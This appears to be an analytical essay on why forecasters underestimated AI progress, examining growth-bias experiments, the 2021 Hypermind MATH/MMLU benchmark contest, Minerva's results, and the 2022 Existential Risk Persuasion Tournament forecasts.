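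Meikle tested this on 802 people. Participants first chose how far apart computers and humans are in intelligence, from a hundred to a million times, in either direction. They then chose how much more intelligent computers become each year, from 1% to 250%. The survey showed them what their answers implied after 50 years, and they rated their agreement with that result from 1 to 7. For example, someone who put humans a thousand times ahead and chose 50% a year would see that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Half the sample answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. People presumably don't mind computers being more intelligent than chimpanzees, so lower agreement in the human version would be a sign of motivated reasoning.

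In two more experiments, Meikle varied the described consequences of AI. In one, participants were asked how much they agreed with statements such as that machines will be able to do most human tasks by 2060. The statements appeared alone, with a good consequence (freedom to pursue one's passions), or with a bad one (mass unemployment). The other experiment described robots as either helping people in their jobs or replacing them. The last column below is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation; psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

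| Comparison | Participants | Mean agreement, unwelcome version | Mean agreement, other version | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers overtake humans, or chimpanzees | 802 | 4.29 | 4.54 | 0.16 |
| The same, among people who chose growth of 50% or more | 318 | 4.31 | 4.89 | 0.36 |
| Bad consequence, or none | 639 (with a third group) | 3.66 | 4.16 | 0.39 |
| Robots replace people, or help them | 909 | 3.48 | 4.09 | 0.34 |

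All four differences are statistically significant and in the direction Meikle predicted, but they are modest. "Reject" is too strong for the first experiment, because the average participant slightly agreed that computers would far surpass humans (the midpoint of the scale is 4).

The human and chimpanzee versions differ in more than how pleasant they are. Participants chose the starting gap themselves, and many people surely think computers are further ahead of chimpanzees than of humans, so the two groups were rating different claims. Participants could also reasonably accept a growth rate for this year but doubt that it will last for 50 years. Someone who put humans a thousand times ahead and chose 250% a year would have read that computers will be more than a septillion times more intelligent than humans, and could disagree without wishful thinking.

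The bad consequences raise a similar problem, because someone can believe that machines will do most tasks and still doubt, on economic grounds, that mass unemployment will follow. If people answered only according to their wishes, they should have agreed more with the statement when it included a good consequence than when it stood alone, but the means were 4.15 and 4.16.

Meikle also used the robot experiment to try to combine the two biases. Participants read that the number of affected jobs would grow by a fixed 50,000, by 10% or by 50% a year, and then rated a claim that robots would take over or help with essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055 respectively. Agreement was slightly lower with 50% growth than with the fixed number, which Meikle counts as support for his hypothesis about growth rates. But anything that happens by 2055 has also happened by 4516, so the claim with the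 later date is safer whatever one believes about growth. The 2055 date is also wrong, because at 50% a year the figures in the question reach all 125 million American jobs in 2038. Meikle had also predicted that unpleasant consequences would make growth bias worse, but found no significant evidence of this.

Other surveys don't show that the public is simply engaging in wishful thinking. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares academics who study AI with members of the public on how likely they think 71 developments are within ten years. In that survey (2024), the public thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity and to escape human control than the experts did, while the experts thought it was more likely to improve health. The experts may be the ones engaged in motivated reasoning, although they also thought AI was more likely to favour certain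 groups of people.

### Can these results explain forecasters' errors?

Meikle infers that growth bias is why people underestimate AI, but the evidence comes from different people. One group didn't know what AI could do, and another underestimated how much bank deposits would grow. The argument also relies on computing power having grown exponentially for decades. If the inference is right, the people who underestimate deposits most should also underestimate AI most. Asking the same people both sets of questions would have been an easy way to check.

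The inference also assumes that AI capability itself grows exponentially. Meikle gives the example of a self-driving car that is 34% as capable as a human driver, which seems far from human level on a linear view but is "only one tripling away" on an exponential one. The exponential view holds only if driving ability triples at regular intervals. Faster chips don't guarantee that, because under the scaling laws a great deal of extra computing power reduces error only slightly. Even the time horizon, the AI measure that looks most exponential, is a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out, and Ge and colleagues dispute that its growth will stay exponential. None of the six studies asked participants to extend a measured AI trend or scored a forecast against what later happened.

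Agreement ratings are also a weak substitute for forecasts. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* included a dummy argument that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the danger.

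I expect little of this to apply to paid forecasters and researchers. They follow AI news, so they would have known about the poker result. They can also use a calculator, which Meikle lists as a limitation of the deposit study. The conceptual part of growth bias could still affect them, since Schonger and Sele found underestimation even in an educated sample that knew about the bias, but Meikle's experiments weren't designed to isolate that part. Motivated reasoning could also affect professionals, though it's hard to see why a high score on a mathematics benchmark would distress them, and people who work at AI companies may well hope for one.

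### Showing people an AI trend

Later experiments have come closer to manipulating what people believe about the pace of AI. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different timelines for AI that could threaten jobs. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that participants who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. Because the researchers supplied the dates, bad extrapolation can't explain the participants' calm. They may have distrusted the prediction or believed that employers adopt technology slowly.

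Fossett and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating AI*, registered a randomised experiment on beliefs about AI progress and decisions about what to learn. The experiment is due to end on 30 September 2026, and they are keeping its design confidential so that participants can't find out about it.

The most useful experiment would show experts the same AI trend on different axes. Ryan and Evers (2021) showed people real Covid-19 case counts from four countries, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis, and asked them to predict the number of cases one, three, five and ten days ahead. There doesn't seem to be a published version of this experiment for AI, though one may exist.

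An experiment to test whether growth bias lowers experts' forecasts would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign superforecasters and AI researchers to see the recent history of training compute or time horizons on either a linear or a logarithmic axis, ask for forecasts six and twelve months ahead, and compare them with the outcomes. If growth bias is the problem, the linear-axis group should give lower, less accurate forecasts, and the gap between the groups should be larger at twelve months than at six. If both groups give the same low forecasts, the axis doesn't explain the error.

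Ryan and Evers also asked whether the growth rate would rise, fall or stay the same, and an AI version of the experiment would need that question. Suppose the time horizon has just doubled from one hour to two in six months. If it keeps doubling at that pace, it will reach 32 hours in two years. A forecaster who adds an hour every six months predicts 6 hours. A forecaster who understands compounding but thinks the doubling time is about to lengthen to a year predicts 8. These forecasts are so close that only the extra question would show that the second forecaster expects a slowdown.

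Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Some participants should see the same numbers labelled as a bank balance, since a forecaster who extends the balance correctly but not the AI trend is influenced by beliefs about AI rather than by difficulty with exponential growth. The experiment should also include trends that may level off, such as benchmark scores above 50%, because a logarithmic axis could raise every forecast, which would look like better judgment in a year when AI beats expectations.

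## The 2021 forecasts of the MATH and MMLU benchmarks

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest to predict AI progress. It ran on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate predictions. Participants gave probability distributions for the highest score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

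Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, and a model gets credit only if its final answer is right. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two test vision. Something Something v2 is a video recognition test, and in adversarial CIFAR-10, systems classify small images subtly altered to fool them.

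The prizes were small. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes over the four years, and two more questions about computing power brought the total to $30,000. Only $3,000 of this was for 2022. If that was split equally among the six questions, the 60 to 70 participants earned an average of about $8 per question.

| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
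| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |

The crowd's 90% intervals contained both vision results but neither language result. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, the crowd thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20% on MATH.

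MATH and MMLU both measure large language models, so one misjudgment about those models could have caused both misses, and the four forecasts aren't separate tests of growth bias. A general tendency to underestimate growth should also have made the vision forecasts too low, but one was only slightly low and the other was too high.

### Did the crowd draw a straight line?

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the crowd predicted scores of 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The table compares those forecasts with three curves that all pass through 6.9% in August 2021 and 12.7% in June 2022.

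| June of | Straight line | Crowd's forecast | Logistic curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| 2023 | 19% | 21% | 23% | 25% |
| 2024 | 25% | 31% | 39% | 48% |
| 2025 | 32% | 52% | 57% | 94% |

The crowd expected progress to speed up, with the yearly gain rising from about 6 points to 21. Its forecast for 2025 is 20 points above the straight line and only 5 below the logistic curve. So these forecasters didn't assume that MATH scores would rise by the same amount each year.

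A milder growth bias could still have contributed, because it would also produce a forecast that curves upwards, but too gently. However, the forecast was already far off in the first year, for which there was hardly any growth to misjudge. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) had introduced the benchmark in March 2021 with a best score of 6.9%, and nobody had published a better score when the contest opened. The Hypermind forecasters therefore had only one number to extend, unlike laboratory subjects, who had several.

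The forecasters did have a trend across models of different sizes, and it was discouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, after extra training on mathematics. The smallest had 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scored 5.4%, while the largest had 1.5 billion and scored 6.9%. Scores therefore rose about 1.3 points with each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, or a model with about 10^35 parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same parameter count, call it impractical, and conclude that large gains on MATH would need new algorithms.

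A forecaster in 2021 who trusted this trend and knew that Google would train a model with 540 billion parameters by spring 2022 would have predicted a MATH score of about 10%. That model, PaLM, scored 8.8%, though the comparison is rough because PaLM lacked the extra mathematics training. So a forecaster who foresaw the growth in model size could still have predicted a lower score than the crowd did. Underestimating that growth therefore can't be the main reason the crowd missed.

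### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematics. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built.

Software that prepares web pages for language models often strips out mathematical notation, so the training text may discuss an equation without including it. Lewkowycz and colleagues first collected web pages and scientific preprints with the formulas intact, 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in all, then continued training the PaLM models on this text. They trained the largest model on 26 billion tokens, less than one full pass through the data.

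They also got the model to write its solutions step by step, by giving it four examples solved that way before each problem.

Finally, they had the largest model solve each problem 64 times and took the most common final answer. This majority voting works because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so wrong answers tend to split the vote. For example, a correct answer that the model reaches in only 30% of its attempts still wins if no single wrong answer turns up more than 10% of the time.

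| Model size (parameters) | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, training on mathematics added about 25 points and voting added about 17. Larger size also helped, but mostly in combination with the training on mathematics. The smallest Minerva, with one attempt per problem, beat both a PaLM model more than 60 times its size and the crowd's forecast.

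A forecaster in August 2021 could reasonably have expected training on more mathematical text to help, but would have found it harder to foresee the gains from step-by-step prompting and majority voting. In the paper that introduced MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that extra training on mathematics problems let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match one 130 times larger. But they had also found that models scored lower when they wrote out their steps before answering. The papers that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for step-by-step prompting and majority voting appeared after the contest opened.

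### One jump on the last possible day

Lewkowycz and colleagues released their paper on 29 June 2022. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) announced the paper's model, Minerva, on Google's research blog on 30 June, the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence.

If Google had waited until July to publish its result, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7%, now well known for being too low, would have been slightly too high for that year.

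That version would also have been misleading. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already available to the public, and it scored 19.1%. This was 6 points above the crowd's forecast, but nobody had published the result. If forecasters had been asked what available models could do, instead of what researchers had published, their forecast would have been moderately too low even without Minerva.

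If Minerva had been released a few days later, the first-year forecast would be judged differently, but the later forecasts would still have been too low. The crowd had predicted 21% for June 2023, and the best score at that time was 69.6%.

The 2023 score also helps distinguish a jump from a steep S-curve. Between March 2021 and June 2022, the log-odds on MATH rose by 2.6. A logistic curve through those two scores gives about 88% for June 2023, but the log-odds rose by only 0.8 over those next 12 months. Progress on MATH slowed sharply right after Minerva, as one would expect if several improvements had arrived at once. The crowd's 2021 forecasts implied gains of about 0.7 in log-odds a year, close to the actual gain in the year after Minerva.

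MMLU scores rose in smaller steps. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, passing the crowd's forecast more than six months before the forecast date, and Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022. Because the two models used equal training compute, an error about how fast compute grows could explain some of the underprediction on MMLU, but not the 7.5 points Chinchilla gained over Gopher.

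### Other forecasters expected even less

Other forecasters, including some whom Steinhardt paid well, were no better than the Hypermind crowd, so the crowd probably didn't do badly just because it was unskilled or didn't try hard for $8.

When the contest opened, Eli Lifland, one of the top-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, posted predictions that were lower than the crowd's on every question about the speed of progress. Lifland particularly doubted that MATH scores would rise as much by 2025 as the crowd expected. In *Personal Forecasting Retrospective* (Lifland, 2022), Lifland attributes the misses on both benchmarks to underestimating how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had drawn them to language models, and to giving too little weight to how quickly models had improved on earlier language benchmarks. Models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE,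 a set of language-understanding tasks, about a year and a half after its release. LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, is an even closer match for MATH. Its scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper.

Lifland's forecasts for MATH and MMLU were far off, but so were nearly everyone else's, and Lifland finished slightly above average in the 2022 round, 70th of 146.

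Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast. The group therefore gave roughly a three-in-four chance that the best score would still be no higher than that four years later. (Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, so these two forecasts may not be fully independent.)

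The crowd's 2021 forecast of 52% for 2025 surprised Steinhardt, who doubted that even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. He believed that most machine learning researchers expected even slower progress than he did, though nobody had collected their predictions. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

These judgments sound like anchoring on difficulty. People saw competition problems that most adults can't solve and concluded that machines wouldn't solve them soon. Hendrycks and colleagues had given 20 of the problems to each of six university students, with an hour to work and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Those scores measure how hard the problems are for people under time pressure, which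 may have little to do with how hard they are for a language model. One reader of Planned Obsolescence who looked through the dataset thought many of the problems, perhaps most, were routine.

Lifland cautions against drawing strong conclusions from two benchmarks. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters instead overestimated progress. Lifland thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that finding.

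### Problems with the forecasting interface

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution participants could enter and showed them the current best score, both of which may have contributed to the errors.

The width limit matters when judging forecasts by whether outcomes fell inside the 90% intervals, because some forecasters would have entered wider intervals without it. Lifland complained about the limit at the time and later estimated its effect. On MMLU, Lifland gave a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the outcome inside the interval. On MATH, Lifland hadn't reached the limit, and thought it 90% likely that the outcome of 50.3% would have been above the 95th percentile even with a better interface.

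The limit could also have distorted the medians, though not necessarily downwards. On one of the questions about computing power, Lifland wanted a lower centre with a longer upper tail but couldn't find a way to enter it. A forecaster in that position might cover the tail by setting the whole distribution too high. Samotsvety used Elicit, which had no such limit, and its forecast was still far too low.

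In a comment on *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), a participant guessed that the displayed scores had pulled down the predictions of less informed forecasters. This is plausible, since a forecaster who knows little about a benchmark needs a starting point. But nobody ran the contest without displaying the scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also can't fully explain the underprediction on MATH, where the crowd predicted that the score would be more than seven times the displayed one by 2025.

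### The forecasts for 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt decided to compete. In July 2022, the research group spent an hour working out what might raise the scores by June 2023. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains their reasoning.

For MATH, the group listed specific ways to improve on Minerva and guessed what each was worth:

- A better method than majority voting could easily add 8 points and perhaps as many as 25.
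- Training on more mathematical text might add 5.
- Better step-by-step prompting might add 3 to 5.
- Training the underlying model on more text for its size, as Chinchilla's developers had done, might add 4.
- A larger model might add a couple more.

Not all of these would happen within a year, so Steinhardt estimated a typical gain of about 21 points, for a score of 71%.

The group then extended the past trend of 2.9 points a month, which gave 85%. But progress on earlier benchmarks had often started with a huge gain and then slowed, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of the old rate, which again gave 71%. Steinhardt also used how often laboratories published relevant models to estimate a 12% chance of no significant progress. The final median was 73%, after a small adjustment towards the Metaculus crowd forecast.

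| Forecast made in summer 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd (median in July) | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | about 82% |
| Straight line at the past monthly rate | 85% | 82% |
| Actual best score | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. On MATH, the crowds and Steinhardt missed by only 3 to 6 points, some too low and some too high, which fits the jump explanation.

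The Hypermind crowd's 72.5% for MMLU is harder to excuse. Chinchilla held the record with 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects. On those subjects, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. Using each model where it was stronger would add

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and bring the total to 74.2%. So the crowd's median for the following June was below what researchers could already have reached by combining two published methods. Steinhardt pointed this out publicly in July, and the crowd had until 14 August to respond. The final outcome was still far outside its range. By October 2022, Google's Flan-PaLM had scored 75.2%, with eight months to go.

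Linearization doesn't explain this miss either. A straight line at the past rate of 1.2 points a month gives about 82%, almost 10 points higher than the crowd's forecast and much closer to the outcome. People in growth experiments sometimes guess below a straight line too, so a stronger growth bias remains possible. But the crowd added 5 points to the displayed score and overlooked a published way to gain 6.7 points, so it seems to have been anchored to that score or poorly informed about the research. Some forecasters may also not have updated their old forecasts, as the same participant suggested.

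### Was Steinhardt right for the right reasons?

In a 2023 review, Steinhardt checked the reasoning behind the two forecasts, because their accuracy could have been luck. The MATH record of 69.6% came from OpenAI researchers who had trained GPT-4 further on mathematics. Steinhardt attributed the largest gain, about 8 points, to training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. A larger model added perhaps 5 points, a better balance between model size and data 4, and more training data 2, while a smaller amount of specialised mathematics training subtracted about 1. These figures are guesses, but most of the factors were on the 2022 list, at roughly the right size.

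Steinhardt also made mistakes that partly cancelled out. In his list, he didn't account for new models training on more data as well as being larger, or for the possibility that the next record-holder would be worse than Minerva in some respects.

The question's rules also affected the result. The same OpenAI researchers had achieved the improvement at the top of Steinhardt's list, a better method than majority voting. It added about 10 points, but it didn't count because they had trained it on data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the score would have been about 80%, near the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st.

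Steinhardt expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger, better general-purpose models, and it did. GPT-4 set the record without any special training for the test.

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd level with or slightly ahead of this effort. He ranked Hypermind last, behind both the experts and the superforecasters who predicted the same benchmarks in a 2022 tournament. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) had only 47 forecasters when it closed in 2025.

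### Where the scores ended up

The best models now score close to the ceiling on both benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, near the 89.8% that Planned Obsolescence gives as expert level, and later models passed that level. On MATH, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% by August 2023, which led people to argue over whether a test meant to be taken without a calculator should allow that. By 2025, the best models scored above 97% on a 500-problem sample of MATH. For that year, the Hypermind crowd had predicted 52% when asked in 2021, and the Metaculus crowd had predicted 88% when asked in 2022.

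The rise from 6.9% to 97% on MATH is a gain of about 6.1 in log-odds, of which Minerva accounts for 2.6. The 2021 crowd had expected a total gain of 2.7 by 2025, so its forecast would have been too low even without Minerva's gain, because the remaining gain was 3.5. (Log-odds are very sensitive near the ceiling, and a final score of 95% would reduce the remainder to 2.9.) Some of that remainder presumably came from another jump, with the reasoning models of late 2024. A single surprise explains most of the crowd's miss in 2022, but it would have had to expect several to forecast 2025 correctly.

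## Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters and experts whom Steinhardt ranked above Hypermind made their predictions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge forecasts, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Most of the tournament was about dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, some as far off as 2100. It also covered AI benchmarks and energy technology, and FRI could check those forecasts within a few years.

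Participants first made their forecasts alone. FRI then put them in online teams with others from their own group (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023), and later mixed the teams so that superforecasters and experts could try to persuade each other. FRI paid for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work. Even so, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views on long-run risks much. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

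### The probabilities they gave to what happened

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results. The benchmark forecasts were for 2024. QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long texts. "Domain experts" are experts answering questions in their own field.

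| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants didn't state the benchmark probabilities directly. They gave percentiles, such as a median and a 95th percentile, the score that they thought the best model had only a 5% chance of beating. An analyst can draw a curve through these percentiles and read off how much of the forecast lies at or above the actual result. (Any smooth forecast gives practically no chance to one exact score, so the probability has to cover a range.)

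Suppose a forecaster's median was 65%, the 95th percentile was 90%, and the best model then scored 87%. Linear interpolation between the two percentiles puts 87% at the 89.6th percentile, which leaves a 10.4% chance of a score that high or higher. A bell curve through the same two percentiles gives a 7.4% chance. The choice of curve changes the result by 3 percentage points in this example, so the difference between 7.2% and 9.3% in the table means little. The difference between 7.2% and 25% is too large to come from that choice.

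All three benchmark results landed in the top fifth of the superforecasters' range. If their forecasts were well calibrated, about a fifth of results should land there, and three independent results would all do so less than 1% of the time. But these results weren't independent, because all three benchmarks test large language models, and one wrong belief about those models could have lowered every forecast.

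The domain experts did fairly well on the benchmarks. The QuALITY result was near the middle of their range, and the other two were between the 75th and 79th percentiles. These underpredictions were mild, and far smaller than the Hypermind crowd's miss on MATH a year earlier.

The apparent size of the MATH miss depends on the cutoff. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* reports that the experts' median for 2024 was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Given those percentiles, a probability of 21.4% corresponds to a score of roughly 87% to 90%. But a separate Metaculus question, Barnett (2021), *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*, resolved at 94.8%, so FRI presumably used an earlier date or stricter rules. If FRI had scored the experts against 94.8%, the result would have been just below their 95th percentile.

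### A straight line would have been too high

Linearization of the scores can't explain why the MATH and MMLU forecasts were too low. At its earlier pace of 2.9 points a month, the best MATH score would have reached 100% by the end of 2023. On MMLU, the past rate of 1.2 points a month led to about 96% by mid-2024, while the actual score was apparently a little under 90%. (The Metaculus crowd's median in 2023 was 90.2%, and it gave even odds that the score would beat the superforecasters' 95th percentile. FRI's 7.2% puts the actual score just below that percentile.)

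Both groups therefore predicted less progress than a straight-line extrapolation would have. Laboratory subjects sometimes predict less than linear growth too, but the series they are shown grow exponentially. Above 50%, the yearly gains on an S-curve get smaller, so these scores had no compounding left for forecasters to underestimate.

Growth bias could still have affected forecasters' beliefs about the causes of progress. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that the superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by only 6% to 11% a year. Anyone who believed that had a reason to expect slower progress on every benchmark.

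### Did the experts do better because they understood scaling?

The experts gave the four AI results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. We would expect this gap if forecasters underpredict AI because they don't know the research on scaling. But the experts may also have heard some important news earlier, or been an unusual group of experts.

Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH was published at the end of June 2022, and the median participant submitted first-stage forecasts in July. At that stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than 5 points above Minerva's score. Steinhardt concludes that the superforecasters had missed the result, perhaps because they ran out of time, and adds that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about it.

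The superforecasters then raised their forecast substantially, and by October their 95th percentile was above 89%. One participant cited the crowd's miss in the first year of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". So a large part of the error in July came from not knowing the current score, which is easy to fix and unrelated to compound growth.

If late news were the whole explanation, the groups should have agreed by October. They didn't, and the gap was larger on MMLU, where Minerva hadn't set the record. (Some superforecasters may never have updated their first answers, which would keep part of the July error in the final numbers.)

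The superforecasters had also heard of scaling. The teams' written arguments, which Hadshar quotes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, discuss the hypothesis that larger models and more data would be enough to reach general AI. Several teams doubted it because they thought current methods had limits that more computing power couldn't remove. Some forecasters may still have known the scaling research only from summaries, which could have made it hard for them to judge how far to trust it.

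A few months of conversation doesn't seem to resolve such disagreements. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interview FRI's research director about a follow-up project in which 22 people with opposite views on the danger from AI each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours. Karger thinks they came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. That disagreement was about extinction, where forecasters get no feedback. On MATH, the superforecasters changed their forecast by more than 30 points in response to one published score.

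The experts were also far from a random sample of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) advertised the tournament on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Effective altruism is a movement for doing good as efficiently as possible, and many of its members follow AI closely because they think it is dangerous. According to commenters on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had been to one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Only five AI experts answered one question about the arrival of advanced AI, and nine answered another. If as few answered the benchmark questions, two or three people with different views could have changed the experts' numbers considerably.

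Some participants had private information. One of them commented on Steinhardt's review that they had known GPT-4's MMLU result many months before the public and had therefore skipped that question. An expert who knew such a result and answered anyway would have made the group look better at forecasting than it was.

Steinhardt's explanation is partly about effort. A year earlier, he had thought that experts underpredicted progress even more than the forecasting crowds did, but he based this on informal hallway conversations. In the tournament, experts had to write down numbers and could earn money for being right. On this view, some of the experts' reputation for underprediction comes from remarks they didn't mean as forecasts.

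### Green hydrogen and direct air capture

Outside AI, the tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake. Both groups expected much more progress by 2024 than occurred in green hydrogen (hydrogen made with renewable electricity) and direct air capture (removing carbon dioxide from ordinary air).

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
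| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

This is good evidence against a general tendency to expect too little from technology. It is weaker evidence against exponential growth bias, which lowers forecasts only for things that actually compound. Someone who badly underestimates compound growth will still predict too much if that growth doesn't happen.

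The capture forecasts suggest that these forecasters could readily imagine fast growth. If the industry was already capturing about 0.01 million tonnes a year in 2022, the median superforecaster expected the amount to grow more than fivefold each year. But superforecasters may have reached that forecast by adding up the planned capacity of plants that companies had announced, rather than by extending a trend.

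Linearization explains very little of the error in the hydrogen forecasts. The cost of hydrogen was expected to fall, and extending a falling cost in a straight line gives a forecast that is too low. This would make forecasters too optimistic, as they were, but the effect is tiny over two years. A cost that falls by 10% a year is at 81% of its starting value after two years, and a straight line puts it at 80%. The superforecasters' median was 40% below the actual cost and the experts' was 53% below it, so they must have expected a much faster fall than the one that took place.

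The energy forecasts also make the experts' lead on AI less impressive. Domain experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy. The AI and energy experts were presumably mostly different people, but experts may tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and in AI that optimism happened to make their forecasts more accurate. Across all the resolved questions, FRI found practically no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts in their own fields.

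### Why simple rules did as well as people

FRI also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters, including superforecasters, did not beat either rule. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

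FRI explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Their success therefore doesn't prove that people can't extrapolate. The no-change rule assumes no growth, which is a worse error than linearization for anything that compounds. If it can keep up with skilled forecasters across 38 questions, few of those questions can have involved much compounding, so the overall scores are weak evidence on whether the participants have growth bias.

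The overall result for the 38 questions doesn't hold for every one. On MATH, the experts' median forecast of 80% was closer to the score implied by FRI's figures than a straight-line extrapolation, which had already reached the maximum score.

The tournament also asked about the share of electricity from solar and wind power, which will provide a better test of growth bias when FRI scores some of those forecasts in 2030. Solar and wind generation have grown quickly for years, so a forecaster with a general growth bias should underestimate their share even without any opinion about AI.

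### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked forecasters in which year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which top school students write proofs for six hard problems. AI systems reached gold-level scores in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening in 2025 or earlier, and experts had given 8.6%.

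This was the largest surprise of the four, and also the one for which growth bias is hardest to test as an explanation, because a system either wins gold or doesn't. In 2022 there was no series of yearly Olympiad scores that a forecaster could have extrapolated, linearly or otherwise.

The forecasters may have misjudged a hidden ability that was growing exponentially, but nobody in 2022 could measure this ability or say whether the threshold for gold was 10 times or 10,000 times away. In principle, misjudging exponential growth could make a predicted date wrong by decades. Suppose that gold requires 100 times today's ability, and that ability doubles every year. It will reach the threshold in under seven years, but a person who adds today's level again each year will expect to wait 99 years. However, a forecaster who understood doubling perfectly and thought the threshold was 10,000 times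 away would have predicted a wait of about 13 years, and would also have been surprised in 2025.

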